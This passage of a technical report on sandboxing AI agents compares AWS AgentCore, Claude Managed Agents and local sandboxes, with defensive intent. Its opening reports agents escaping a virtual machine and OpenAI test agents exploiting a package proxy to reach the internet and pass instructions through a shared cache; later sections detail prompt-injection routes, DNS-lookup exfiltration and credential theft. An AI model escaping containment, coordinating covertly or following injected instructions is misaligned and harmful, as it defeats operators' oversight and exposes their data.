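These records show the flaws found so far, mostly by human researchers. In its August 2026 test, Trail of Bits found that the agent could escape an ordinary virtual machine even after the operator had installed the available updates. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses the finding and quotes the company's explanation that such a machine has too much attack surface and that even a display adds to it. The result doesn't transfer directly to the smaller microVM engines in the study, but it makes a 44-day lag look more dangerous, since an agent may be able to exploit a published flaw sooner than most human attackers would.

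Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes agents at OpenAI whose only permitted route to the network was a proxy for downloading software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used it to reach the internet and to post messages dividing up work among themselves. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the proxy's server without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

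Green draws a more general argument from the message board, in a passage that Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his weblog. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. A worm of this kind requires a text that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the text on. He thinks all the conditions for such a worm exist if personal assistants replace the test agents and email, Slack or shared documents replace the cache.

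A compromised agent could pass instructions to other agents without any flaw in Firecracker or gVisor, and answering the study's four questions would not reveal this danger. Suppose a company runs several bug-fixing agents, each in its own fully patched microVM, and the only address they share is a package cache. If a malicious file takes over one agent, that agent could leave instructions for the others in the cache. Giving each agent its own cache would prevent this, but agents that work on the same repository could still leave text for one another in the code.

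## Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of Amazon Web Services (AWS) products for building and running AI agents. One of them, Code Interpreter, runs an agent's code in a Firecracker microVM, the kind that withstood Trail of Bits' test. But from at least September 2025 until April 2026, apart from a short-lived fix in November, code in that microVM could exchange data with outside servers, even in a mode that AWS had advertised as completely isolated. The network and identity settings around Firecracker allowed this, so the researchers who showed it didn't need a flaw in Firecracker itself.

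BeyondTrust (2026), the security company whose researchers first reported the problem, praises AWS for using full virtual machines and thinks some other vendors' isolation is weaker.

Code Interpreter mostly analyses data, so a spreadsheet task illustrates it better than the bug-fix task. Suppose a customer uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures to a company's chatbot and asks for monthly totals. The model writes a short Python program, Code Interpreter runs it, and the chatbot reports the answer. Whoever made the spreadsheet can put text in it that the model mistakes for instructions, and the model may then write a harmful program. An attacker might also compromise any of the more than 270 third-party packages that come with Code Interpreter. The company therefore has to plan for hostile code inside the microVM.

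### Three network modes and the original promise

A customer who creates a code interpreter must choose one of three network settings, according to AWS's technical reference *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*.

| Mode | What code can contact | What the customer has to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The whole internet | Nothing |
| Sandbox | Amazon's S3 file storage | Nothing beyond permissions for the storage |
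| VPC | Whatever the customer's own private network on AWS allows | The private network, its firewall rules and its connections to AWS services |

A VPC (virtual private cloud) is a private network that a customer defines inside AWS. Customers can overlook the VPC option because, as of July 2026, the console instructions in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* list only Sandbox and Public.

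AWS originally described Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", even though code in this mode could use S3. According to BeyondTrust, S3 access was a key customer requirement when AWS built the service. AWS now describes the mode as having "limited external network access".

### How data got out through name lookups

BeyondTrust's researchers used Sandbox mode to run a program that tried to contact a server they controlled. The connection failed, as AWS had promised, but the server still received the DNS query that the program had made to find the server's address.

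A DNS query can carry data to the domain's owner, who can send data back in the reply. Code in the sandbox can therefore receive commands and return results without opening a connection to the attacker. Each lookup carries little data, so copying a large database would be slow, but a password or a customer list is small enough to send this way.

In October 2025, BeyondTrust provided the full demonstration that AWS had requested. A doctored spreadsheet led the model to write a program that gave the researchers remote control of the interpreter. They used it to read fake customer records, keys and revenue figures from storage they had set up for the test.

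Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same weakness in Sandbox mode. They noticed that the microVM held an address for uploading logs to S3, which it could use only by looking up the name of an S3 server. They checked whether it could also look up unrelated names, found that it could, and used these lookups to send out a test secret.

The log address was less serious. It let code write to AWS's own storage, but only to one fixed place, and AWS told the researchers that its logging software used it. They also learned an internal AWS account number, which by itself gave them no access.

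### Credentials from the metadata service

Code Interpreter can use a customer's storage only if the customer assigns it a role, a set of permissions that AWS turns into temporary credentials. The microVM's metadata service gives those credentials to the code running inside the microVM.

Unit 42 found that the metadata service gave out credentials in reply to a simple web request. A newer version requires a program to get a session token first and include it in later requests. This protects against a common flaw that lets an attacker make a web application fetch an address the attacker chooses, because the attacker usually can't make the application get and send a token too.

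The missing token mattered most for AgentCore Runtime, the service that runs the agent's main program. Runtime isn't meant to run code from strangers, but if an agent's program had this kind of flaw, an attacker could have stolen its credentials from outside. The token makes little difference in Code Interpreter, because code running there can request one itself.

On 14 February 2026, AWS began requiring the token for all newly deployed agents and gave customers a way to require it for older ones. Code Interpreter still accepts requests without the token by default in accounts that had used these services before that date, but requires it in all other accounts.

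Under either setting, Code Interpreter gives the code usable credentials by design, whereas Deno's placeholders and E2B's credential proxy keep secrets out of the sandbox. While lookups were open, hostile code could use them to send the credentials to an attacker. Until the credentials expired, the attacker could normally use them from another computer, where Sandbox mode's network limits would not apply.

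### What the role lets an attacker reach

The harm therefore depended heavily on the role. AWS publishes a starter toolkit that creates a default role for AgentCore. BeyondTrust found that this role could read every S3 bucket (a named store of files) in the customer's account. It also had full access to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and to every entry in Secrets Manager, where customers keep passwords and keys. Other published code examples for AgentCore used the same role.

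In the spreadsheet example, the same attack has very different results under different roles.

| Permissions of the interpreter's role | What hostile code could have sent out |
|---|---|
| None | The uploaded spreadsheet and anything else in that session |
| Read one bucket, which holds the chatbot's uploads | Also the spreadsheets that other customers uploaded |
| The toolkit's default | Also files in every other bucket, the company's DynamoDB databases and all its stored secrets |

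If a role is limited to one bucket, an attacker can still steal that bucket's contents, which is serious if it holds every customer's uploads. But the attacker can't reach payroll files and backups in other buckets. The toolkit's role has no such limit, and the stored secrets can extend the damage beyond AWS, because they may include passwords for a payment service or another company's systems. Full access to the databases also lets an attacker change or delete records.

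Customers can easily give an interpreter too many permissions even without the toolkit. Code Interpreter, Runtime and Gateway (the part of AgentCore that connects agents to tools) can all use the same role. A gateway may need to read stored secrets, and a developer who reuses its role for the code interpreter gives the interpreter access it doesn't need. Unit 42 adds that customers who trusted the isolation promise often gave Sandbox-mode interpreters powerful roles that they would never have given to an interpreter with internet access.

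The agent's own role matters too. The second part of Unit 42's research, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, calls the toolkit's permissions "Agent God Mode". According to a summary of it, the default role lets an agent read and change the memory of every other agent in the account, and run code in any of the account's interpreters. Each interpreter acts with its own role, so an agent with few permissions could use an interpreter that has many. A company that gives its spreadsheet interpreter access to one bucket should therefore also specify which interpreters the chatbot may call.

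### From "intended" to fixed

AWS took seven and a half months to settle on a fix, and changed its position twice along the way:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reports the open lookups. AWS reproduces the problem by 4 September.
- **22 October:** AWS acknowledges the impact after seeing the full demonstration.
- **1 November:** AWS puts a first fix into service.
- **17 November:** AWS tells the researchers that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a more robust one. On the same day, Unit 42 reports its own findings.
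- **23 December:** AWS decides against a fix and says it will change its description of Sandbox mode instead.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust publishes its research, with a statement from AWS that the service is working as expected. AWS directs customers who need complete isolation to VPC mode.
- **7 April:** Unit 42 publishes the first part of its research.
- **15 April:** AWS closes the lookup channel in Sandbox mode.
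- **22 April:** BeyondTrust updates its article to record that data can no longer leave this way.

Many accounts still describe the flaw as unpatched. *AgentCore 2026* (2026), an online description of the attack, still listed AWS's verdict as "Won't fix" and the status as "ongoing" in late May, more than a month after the fix. BeyondTrust's original article may have contributed to this, because BeyondTrust put the update at the top but left the older text below it, including an FAQ answer that says AWS has not fixed the problem. Unit 42's article covers the new documentation and the February changes but not the April fix.

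An independent test provides further evidence of the update. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) describes testing all three modes in AWS's Frankfurt region on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, lookups of outside domain names failed. Names of AWS services still resolved, but S3 was the only service tested that code could connect to. Gebala believes AWS made the change before 7 April, but a test on 26 April can't confirm that. The 15 April date comes from the researchers who were in contact with AWS about the flaw.

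### AWS's case

AWS argued that Sandbox mode was a middle option. It allowed connections only to S3 and needed almost no setup, but it left DNS lookups on because programs need them to find S3 servers. Customers who wanted control over lookups could use VPC mode. AWS reproduced the reported problem within days and attempted a fix in November. Withdrawing the fix may have been reasonable if it was breaking customers' programs, although AWS did not publicly explain what the "other factors" were.

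The attack also depended on customers' choices. An attacker first needed a way to get code into the interpreter, and could read little of value from storage if the customer had assigned a role with narrow permissions.

The argument about S3 is weakened by the fact that sandbox mode only needs to look up Amazon's names to find an S3 server, not every name on the internet. It has worked with that narrower rule since April. When customers chose the mode and its role, AWS's documentation promised no external access. AWS also supplied the broad default role, so it is hard to blame customers alone for excessive permissions.

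AWS gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 a week after deciding not to fix it. Gebala reports that it never received a CVE, because AWS classed the behaviour as documented. A buyer comparing products by their published CVEs, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov did for engines, would have missed it.

### VPC mode still needs a filter for lookups

Moving to VPC mode, as AWS advised, may not have fixed the problem for customers. Gebala set up a private network with no route to the internet, and code in the interpreter could still look up Google's address. The connection to Google then failed, but a lookup alone can carry data. By default, a VPC sends lookups to a resolver run by AWS, which resolves any public name even when the network has no internet access.

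The customer has to add Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters DNS lookups by domain name. Gebala allowed Amazon's own domain names, blocked all others and repeated the test on the same interpreter. Outside names no longer resolved, while AWS services still worked. The test didn't include sending data to an outside server, so it doesn't demonstrate actual data theft.

By late April, Sandbox mode blocked outside lookups by default, while VPC mode blocked them only after extra configuration. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes a rule that checks only the network mode and marks interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant. The rule would pass Gebala's first VPC setup, which allowed outside lookups, and fail the Sandbox setup, which blocked them. It is useful to a company whose policy requires private networking, but it doesn't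 test whether data can leave.

The rule covers only interpreters that customers create. AWS also provides a ready-made one, which Gebala found in the console but not in the list AWS returns to automated tools. A company that relies on that list could miss interpreters its agents are using.

In a sample design for a private agent network, AWS's *Network architecture* estimates that the filter costs less than $1 a month, compared with about $102 for seven private connections to AWS services. The filter can run in observation or enforcement mode. In observation mode, it presumably records suspicious lookups without stopping them.

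Some risk remains in Sandbox mode because code there can still reach S3, which other AWS customers also use. Gebala suggests that hostile code could copy data to an attacker's bucket if the interpreter's role permits it, and recommends a narrow role as the defence. That may not be enough, because a role limits only the requests made with its own credentials. In the Claude Cowork case, a malicious file got data out through an approved service by using someone else's account. Gebala didn't test either possibility, and AWS may have controls that prevent them.

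### What Nitro Sandboxes change

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). Customers can use them to run their own agents in microVMs. They work with Amazon's Kubernetes service (EKS), its other container service (ECS), and programs on ordinary rented servers.

Each container that the customer selects gets its own microVM. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, explains that the microVM runs beside the customer's server, using that server's processor time and memory, rather than nested inside it. AWS says this is almost as fast as running without the extra layer.

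EKS customers can turn the feature on with one line in a workload's settings, at no extra charge. But InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists limits from AWS's documentation. Sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly, a server can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and on processors that run two threads per core, sandboxes get only half the computing power. A company that runs many small agents on one server might need to rent more servers.

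There are two modes. The isolated mode protects the server and neighbouring workloads from code in the sandbox. The confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the server's administrators. In this mode, AWS can withhold an encryption key until it receives cryptographic proof that the sandbox is running the approved software.

That proof is less useful for an agent than for an ordinary program. It can show that the sandbox started with the right software, but an agent then writes and runs new code that nobody has approved. If a malicious spreadsheet takes over an agent that already has a key, the attacker may be able to use the key even though the proof was correct.

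For the bug-fix task, Nitro Sandboxes would make it much harder for a malicious package to reach other agents on the same server, but would not stop it from sending the source code out. Cross tells customers to restrict outgoing traffic separately, with network policies and firewall rules, although the same article suggests that a sandbox has no path to the outside network. A customer should test that claim before relying on it. AWS's earlier guide to running Agent Sandbox on EKS also handles isolation and network access separately, using gVisor to isolate the code and adding network policies for each tenant.

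Customers are also still responsible for roles. Cross describes an agent whose role only allows it to call models on Bedrock. Hostile code that took over that agent could run up a bill but could not use the role to read the company's storage. With a role as broad as the AgentCore toolkit's, the same code could read every bucket in the account from inside a Nitro Sandbox if the network rules let it reach S3.

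## Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service that Anthropic released as a public beta in April 2026. The customer chooses a model, tools and network rules, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. The service sends the sandbox's outgoing traffic through a proxy and is designed to keep credentials out of the sandbox, whereas AWS's Code Interpreter gives working credentials to the code in its microVM.

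Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version kept credentials in the same container as the agent's code. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic didn't want to rely only on limiting what the tokens could do, because that requires assumptions about what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

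The current design separates the harness, which calls the model and passes on its tool calls, from the sandbox where code runs. It also keeps the session log outside the sandbox, so hostile code inside shouldn't be able to rewrite the record of what the agent did.

### The container and the allowlist

Each session gets its own Linux container, with up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the API can reach the whole internet by default, apart from a general safety blocklist, while those created through Claude Studio start in a limited network mode.

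In limited mode, the sandbox can contact only hosts on the customer's allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, an entry can name an exact hostname or cover all of a site's subdomains, but it can't include a port or a path. The list also applies to Claude's web search and fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers and could otherwise reach sites that the sandbox can't.

The bug-fixing agent needs a package registry, and one setting allows access to all the common ones. That setting also allows access to GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, so, as with Daytona's list, a malicious package might be able to upload the company's source code to the package author's account.

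The customer can avoid this by listing only the registry that the project uses, but the agent then has to install the packages itself, because Anthropic installs packages in advance only if the broader setting is on. A GitHub repository attached to the session stays available in limited mode, so GitHub doesn't have to be on the list.

### Pluto Security's tests

In April, Pluto Security (2026) created an agent in limited mode and allowed it to reach only GitHub's API. Its researchers had the agent run commands that showed how the container was set up, then tried to reach other destinations. The container ran on gVisor, and the agent's code had root privileges. Pluto considers the root access deliberate because gVisor is the security boundary.

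Three independent layers kept traffic from going around the proxy:

- The container had no DNS resolver, so programs in it couldn't look up outside addresses.
- A firewall outside the container blocked direct connections, even to a known numeric address.
- The proxy checked a signed token on every request and refused any host that the token didn't list.

Removing the settings that direct programs to the proxy did not get around the restrictions, because the first two layers still applied. Pointing those settings at another server failed too. Requests to the metadata service were exempt from the proxy, but the network gateway dropped them. The missing DNS resolver also matters because data could leave AWS's Sandbox mode through open DNS lookups.

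The proxy decrypts the traffic it inspects. Anthropic can therefore see the contents of requests, including any key that a customer puts in one.

The proxy token was in the container's environment variables, where any program could read it. It contained the IDs of the customer's organisation and the session, a field showing whether the organisation was subject to US health privacy rules, and the full list of allowed hosts. Pluto couldn't use the token from a different container, and the token's signature prevents anyone from altering it. Pluto argues that an attacker could learn from the list where to send stolen data, and that a token with no readable contents would work just as well.

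Hiding the list would probably only slow an attacker down, because code in the sandbox can test likely hosts one by one to find which ones the proxy blocks. The organisation's details are harder to guess, and there is no obvious need for the proxy to disclose them to the sandbox.

The token also showed that Anthropic had added six hosts to Pluto's allowlist: its main API, a staging version of that API, an internal software registry, the error-reporting service Sentry and two addresses for Statsig, which manages feature settings. None of them appeared in the configuration that Anthropic returned to the customer. In a later guide, Pluto Security says such additions are expected because the platform has to communicate with Anthropic's systems, but advises customers to include them in their threat models.

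That advice seems right, because the files stolen in the Claude Cowork case left through Anthropic's own API. Pluto didn't test whether the same thing could happen here, or whether the proxy restricts what the sandbox can do at the six hosts.

### Changes since April

Pluto reported its findings to Anthropic but doesn't quote a reply, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded publicly. According to Anthropic's network documentation from late November, limited mode allows no hosts unless the customer adds some. The documentation doesn't mention the six extra hosts, so either Anthropic has removed them or the documentation is still incomplete.

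Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. If the token is still readable, a customer can settle the question by comparing the token's list with the configured one. An automated check from LatticeFlow AI would miss any difference, because it reads only the configured setting and doesn't test what the sandbox can reach.

Pluto found little security guidance in April, but the current network page has a section on the risks of open access. Anthropic has also added a way for its servers to check each tool call before it runs. Since 12 November, customers have been able to run a self-hosted version of the service. But an agent created through the API with default settings still has open network access and runs commands without approval.

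### One request through the vault

The vault is Anthropic's store for customers' credentials. Once the agent has fixed the bug, it can open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, through GitHub's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The table combines the descriptions in *Scaling Managed Agents* and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, and leaves out any copy of the token that the customer keeps.

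| Step | What happens | Who holds the real token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer stores a GitHub token in the vault, tied to the MCP server's address | The vault |
| 2 | The customer starts a session and gives the vault's ID | The vault |
| 3 | Claude asks to open a pull request, and the harness passes the request to a credential proxy | The vault |
| 4 | The proxy uses a token tied to the session to fetch the GitHub token | The vault and the proxy |
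| 5 | The proxy sends the request to the MCP server with the GitHub token attached | The vault, the proxy and the MCP server |
| 6 | The result goes back to the harness and then to Claude | The vault; neither Claude nor the harness has received the token |

The sandbox never holds the token, but the customer has to trust Anthropic, which runs both the vault and the proxy.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a second method for command-line tools. This method puts a placeholder in an environment variable, much as Deno does. OpenAI documents the same design for its hosted sandboxes.

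By default, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in the body of a request as well as its headers. The body often contains text that the agent is working on, so the key could end up in something the receiving service stores, such as a comment. Anthropic recommends inserting the key only in headers, where most services expect it.

Some programs exchange a key for a temporary session token, and that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Others use the key to calculate a signature, which is wrong if they have only a placeholder. Customers can get around this by putting the real key in the sandbox, but they then lose the vault's protection.

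### Stealing a key and misusing its authority

Pluto Security calls the vault the platform's strongest security property, but adds that an attacker who controls Claude's reasoning can still misuse Claude's permissions.

In *Sandboxes Are Not Security*, Snoeck describes this as confusing isolation with authorisation. Isolation limits what a program can touch on its own machine, and authorisation limits what it can do on someone's behalf. An agent with a valid database credential can delete the production data without escaping the sandbox. Snoeck is discussing credentials kept inside the sandbox, but moving them to a proxy doesn't change this, because the database receives the same valid request.

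Stealing a token is still worse than misleading the agent, because a stolen token works from any computer. An attacker who only misleads the agent must act through the proxy, under its rules, and while the session is running. If the company notices, it can stop the attack by ending the session.

An attack may be hard to notice. Anthropic warns that when an injected instruction makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The session log records the agent's tool calls, but hi120ki points out in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that customers can't monitor individual processes in the sandbox. If an install script starts another program, the log may show only the command that installed the package.

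According to hi120ki, anyone with an API key for a company's workspace can start a session with any vault in it. An employee could therefore select a colleague's vault and have the agent read documents that only the colleague is allowed to open. hi120ki recommends reserving direct access for administrators and giving everyone else an interface where they can register and use only their own credentials.

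### Limiting the repository token

For the bug fix, the customer attaches the repository to the session and supplies a token for it. Sources differ on what happens to the token. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic uses it to copy the repository and wires it into the local Git settings. hi120ki takes this to mean that the token is embedded there. If so, code in the sandbox might be able to read it. *Managed Agents*, a third-party copy of an instruction file for Claude's API, describes a separate Git proxy that adds the token after a request leaves the sandbox. A customer can check by attaching a test repository with a disposable token and searching the container for the token.

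Even if the token stays outside the sandbox, an install script could run an ordinary Git command and have the proxy authenticate it, so the token's permissions still matter. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises customers to grant the minimum permissions, but lists GitHub's broad "repo" scope for both copying private repositories and creating pull requests. A token with that scope normally works on every repository its owner can reach. hi120ki notes that the vault can't narrow a token's scopes, so the customer has to limit them when creating the token. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to one repository and to read-only access.

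The customer can combine narrow tokens with the platform's other controls:

1. Attach the repository with a token that can read that repository and nothing else.
2. Put a separate token in the vault for GitHub's MCP server, with permission to write to the same repository.
3. Enable only the MCP tools that the task needs, such as those for creating a branch, committing changes and opening a pull request.
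4. Require a person's approval for each of those tools.

With this arrangement, an install script shouldn't be able to push anything by itself. It would have to mislead Claude into calling an MCP tool, and a person would have to approve the call. The table shows how each control handles three harmful requests Claude might make through the MCP server.

| Harmful request | Token limited to one repository | Only the necessary tools enabled | Approval of each write |
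|---|---|---|---|
| Copy code into the project from another private repository | Blocks it | May not help, since the task needs reading tools | May reveal it when the agent commits the code |
| Delete a branch | Doesn't block it, because the token can write | Blocks it if no enabled tool can delete | Shows the request to a person |
| Hide a back door in the bug fix | Doesn't block it | Doesn't block it | Helps only if the person reads the code |

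The back door is the hardest to stop because the request looks exactly like the one the company wants. Limiting HTTP methods doesn't help, since a good fix and a bad one use the same method. Such limits are more useful when the agent calls GitHub's API directly, where a rule could allow reads and block deletions. Anthropic's allowlist can't hold such a rule because it lists only hosts. A customer who runs the sandboxes on Cloudflare can write one in Cloudflare's outbound proxy, according to WWT's *Announcing Claude Managed Agents on Cloudflare*.

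Whether Claude needs approval also depends on which tool it uses. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that MCP tools require approval by default, but the built-in tools, including the command line, don't. If the attached repository's token has write access, Claude can push from the command line without approval and needs it only to open the pull request. Requiring approval for every command would prevent this, but people who see many requests stop reading them closely, as Claude Code's users did. Making the attached token read-only and requiring approval only for the few calls that change the repository is probably better.

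Under the newer "auto" policy, Anthropic's servers run, refuse or pause each call, based partly on what the user has asked for. Text in files or web pages doesn't count as the user's wishes, which should help against hidden instructions, but everything in a user message does. If the company's software pastes a bug report from the public into that message, its author can influence which calls the servers allow. Anthropic advises requiring a person's approval for any tool that a stranger shouldn't be able to use without review.

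## Sandboxes installed on a developer's machine

Anthropic runs the sandboxes for Managed Agents on its own servers by default, but many developers run coding agents on their laptops. Besides the agent's project, a laptop usually holds things like SSH keys, cloud credentials and other repositories. A developer can install a separate sandbox to keep the agent away from them.

Four products made to sandbox AI agents on a developer's machine are nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and NVIDIA OpenShell. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compared them for the security company Kudelski Security on 23 November. The table shows how each one works by default.

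| Product | Isolation type | Files the agent can reach | Network access | Where secrets sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nono | OS-level sandbox | Those that its policy allows | Apparently open | Outside; a stand-in sits inside |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | The current project folder, with changes written straight to the laptop | Depends on a preset that the developer picks at first use | Outside; a proxy on the laptop adds them |
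| microsandbox | MicroVM | Folders that the developer shares at the start | Public internet open; private addresses and metadata service blocked | Outside; a placeholder sits inside |
| OpenShell | Container with extra kernel limits | Working folders named in its policy | Closed, except for destinations in its default policy | Outside; a proxy adds them |

### Four ways to separate the agent from the laptop

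nono limits an ordinary process. Help Net Security's *Nono* explains that it uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and that Windows users have to run it inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. The limits last for the life of the process, and any program that the agent starts inherits them. The agent works directly on the laptop with the developer's usual tools, so the policy has to distinguish the files it needs from everything else there.

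TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a September 2026 test of this. TNG set up a fake project with API keys in a file named .env, then told agents running Claude models to attack the sandbox. On Linux, nono could not hide the .env file inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, probably because a Landlock rule grants access to a folder and everything in it, and no later rule can exclude a single file. TNG also found that restricting the network took careful configuration, which suggests that nono leaves it open by default. TNG had an interest in the result because it developed two of the four tools tested.

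A developer can avoid the .env problem by keeping real keys out of the project. nono can give a tool a stand-in credential, and a credential proxy gets the real one from the laptop's password store.

microsandbox gives each sandbox its own kernel, and it leaked no details of the host when Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured it. Its default network rule protects the developer's other machines better than it protects the source code. microsandbox blocks private addresses, the laptop itself and the metadata service, but a malicious package can still send code to any public server until the developer sets an allowlist or turns the network off.

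microsandbox protects secrets with placeholders, much as Deno does, but warns that an approved service could misuse the key or send it back in a reply. Docker tries to deal with the second problem for one kind of secret, by searching replies for the key and masking it. It recognises several encoded forms, but it cannot catch every way in which a service might alter a key before returning it.

OpenShell normally runs the agent in a container. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), a promotional page that recommends OpenShell, describes a two-command setup that uses Docker to start OpenShell's gateway on the laptop. The setup also adds Landlock and a system-call filter. It restricts an attacker far more than the Daytona container that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, which had no filter. But the container still shares a kernel with its host, so a kernel flaw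 such as Copy Fail could affect it too. On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so the container shares the virtual machine's kernel.

### What Docker blocks

A developer starts a Docker sandbox with one command in the project folder. The agent runs inside a microVM, where it has administrator rights and a private copy of Docker for building containers. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, no setting lets the agent use the laptop's Docker service, contact other sandboxes directly, or open files outside the folders the developer shares.

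By default, every TCP connection, including web traffic and SSH, needs a rule that allows its destination. UDP, which some video and name-lookup traffic uses, is blocked unless the developer enables an experimental feature and adds a rule. Outbound ICMP, which the ping command uses, is always blocked. DNS queries go to a resolver that applies the same network policy, which should prevent the kind of data leak that occurred through DNS in AWS's Sandbox mode. Docker used to block SSH with no way to allow it, so older guides may describe stricter limits than the current ones.

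How much this blocks in practice depends on a choice the developer makes. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets, and Docker asks for one the first time somebody runs a sandbox:

- **Open** allows all TCP traffic.
- **Balanced** allows a list of common development services and blocks other destinations.
- **Locked Down** allows only what the developer or a kit (an add-on that sets up an agent or tool) has listed.

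Open has a single rule that allows every destination, so the default of blocking traffic no longer has any effect. A University of Cambridge team that is trying out the product starts every sandbox on Balanced. The team's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends listing a project's extra domains in a file beside the code, where a colleague can review each addition.

Docker's Balanced policy still allows access to code hosts, package registries and cloud services. Docker warns that entries such as the one for all of googleapis.com reach many services unrelated to AI. A recent version added Azure's file storage to the list. As with Daytona's managed list, source code could leave through an approved service.

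When a request matches no rule under Balanced or Locked Down, Docker blocks it and asks the developer for approval. This helps when a project needs an unusual registry, but developers may approve carelessly if the prompts are frequent.

### What Docker shares with the agent

The default command gives the agent access to the project folder itself, so its edits change the files on the laptop immediately. This lets a developer watch the work in an editor, but it also lets hostile code reach the laptop without exploiting a flaw in the microVM.

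If an agent changes the Git hook that runs at each commit, the new version runs on the laptop, with the developer's permissions, the next time the developer commits. Docker's *Isolation layers* notes that the usual command for reviewing changes does not show hooks, so the developer has to check them separately. Build scripts and editor settings carry a similar risk. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like those of an untrusted contributor.

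Clone mode removes most of this risk. Docker shares the repository read-only, and the agent works on its own copy inside the microVM. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to keep. But the read-only share covers the whole folder, including files that Git ignores, so the agent can still read keys stored in a .env file.

When a developer stores a key with Docker, a proxy on the laptop writes the real key into the header of each matching request. Docker's *Manage credentials* shows which addresses receive each key. A GitHub token goes to six addresses, including GitHub's site for sharing text snippets, so code in the sandbox may be able to publish under the developer's name if the token permits it. Every sandbox on the laptop can use a stored key unless the developer limits it to one sandbox.

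According to Docker's overview of its defaults, a sandbox gets no credentials unless the developer provides them, but the overview omits an exception for SSH. If the developer uses an SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request, Docker connects the sandbox to it by default. The keys stay on the laptop, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. A malicious install script could therefore sign a commit as the developer, or log in to a server if the network rules allow the connection.

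The sandbox also has smaller gaps in its isolation. Code inside it can put text on the laptop's clipboard, which is dangerous if the developer later pastes it into a terminal. Local MCP tool servers run on the laptop, outside the microVM.

Docker also shares a folder of agent skills (instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular jobs) among sandboxes. Docker lists the folder as read-only by default, but a diagram description in its security overview says that agents can write to it. An agent with write access could plant instructions for agents in other sandboxes, much as OpenAI's test agents did through a package cache. A developer can avoid this risk by turning off the shared folder when creating a sandbox.

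### Rules for each program and limits on a process

In a Docker sandbox, every program gets the same network access, whereas OpenShell specifies which programs may contact each destination. In an example from NVIDIA's *What is the best way to scope per-tool permissions for AI agents* (2026), two Python package installers may contact the PyPI registry, and Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool may contact GitHub's API. If a malicious package runs its own program, that program is on neither list and cannot reach either site.

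NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains how the proxy identifies a program. The proxy uses the kernel to find which file started the connection, and it takes a fingerprint of that file the first time the program uses the network. If something replaces the file later in the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy blocks the connection. This check would not detect a replacement made before the first connection.

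Hostile code can also start a program that is on the list. An install script that cannot contact GitHub itself could run GitHub's command-line tool to make the request. Per-program rules therefore leave hostile code fewer ways to reach the network, but they allow a listed program's request whether the agent or a malicious script started the program.

OpenShell can also inspect requests, but two of its defaults are weaker than a developer might expect. Unless a rule names a protocol, the proxy checks only the host, port and program. If the developer adds rules about what a request may do, OpenShell starts in audit mode, which records violations but lets them through. Until the developer turns on enforcement, an agent can delete a branch even if the policy forbids it. NVIDIA recommends using audit mode to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to enforcement.

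OpenShell's network rules can change while the sandbox runs, but its file rules cannot. If the agent tries to reach a new host, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the developer. If the developer approves it, the host stays allowed until somebody deletes and recreates the sandbox, so a host approved in a hurry can remain reachable after the task ends.

A mistake in choosing an agent's policy has a safer result. In May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the default policy worked for Claude Code, partly covered the agent OpenCode and did not cover OpenAI's Codex. Codex would have been unable to contact its model unless the developer wrote a policy for it.

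nono began with a simpler arrangement, in which one set of limits covers the agent and everything it starts. With such a policy, the install script has the same access as the agent. A newer feature gives each tool call its own file access, network destinations and stand-in credential, all of which expire when the call ends. This could separate installing packages from running tests more cleanly than OpenShell does, since the same program may need different access at different times. It also gives the developer more policies to write.

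### What isolation costs in time

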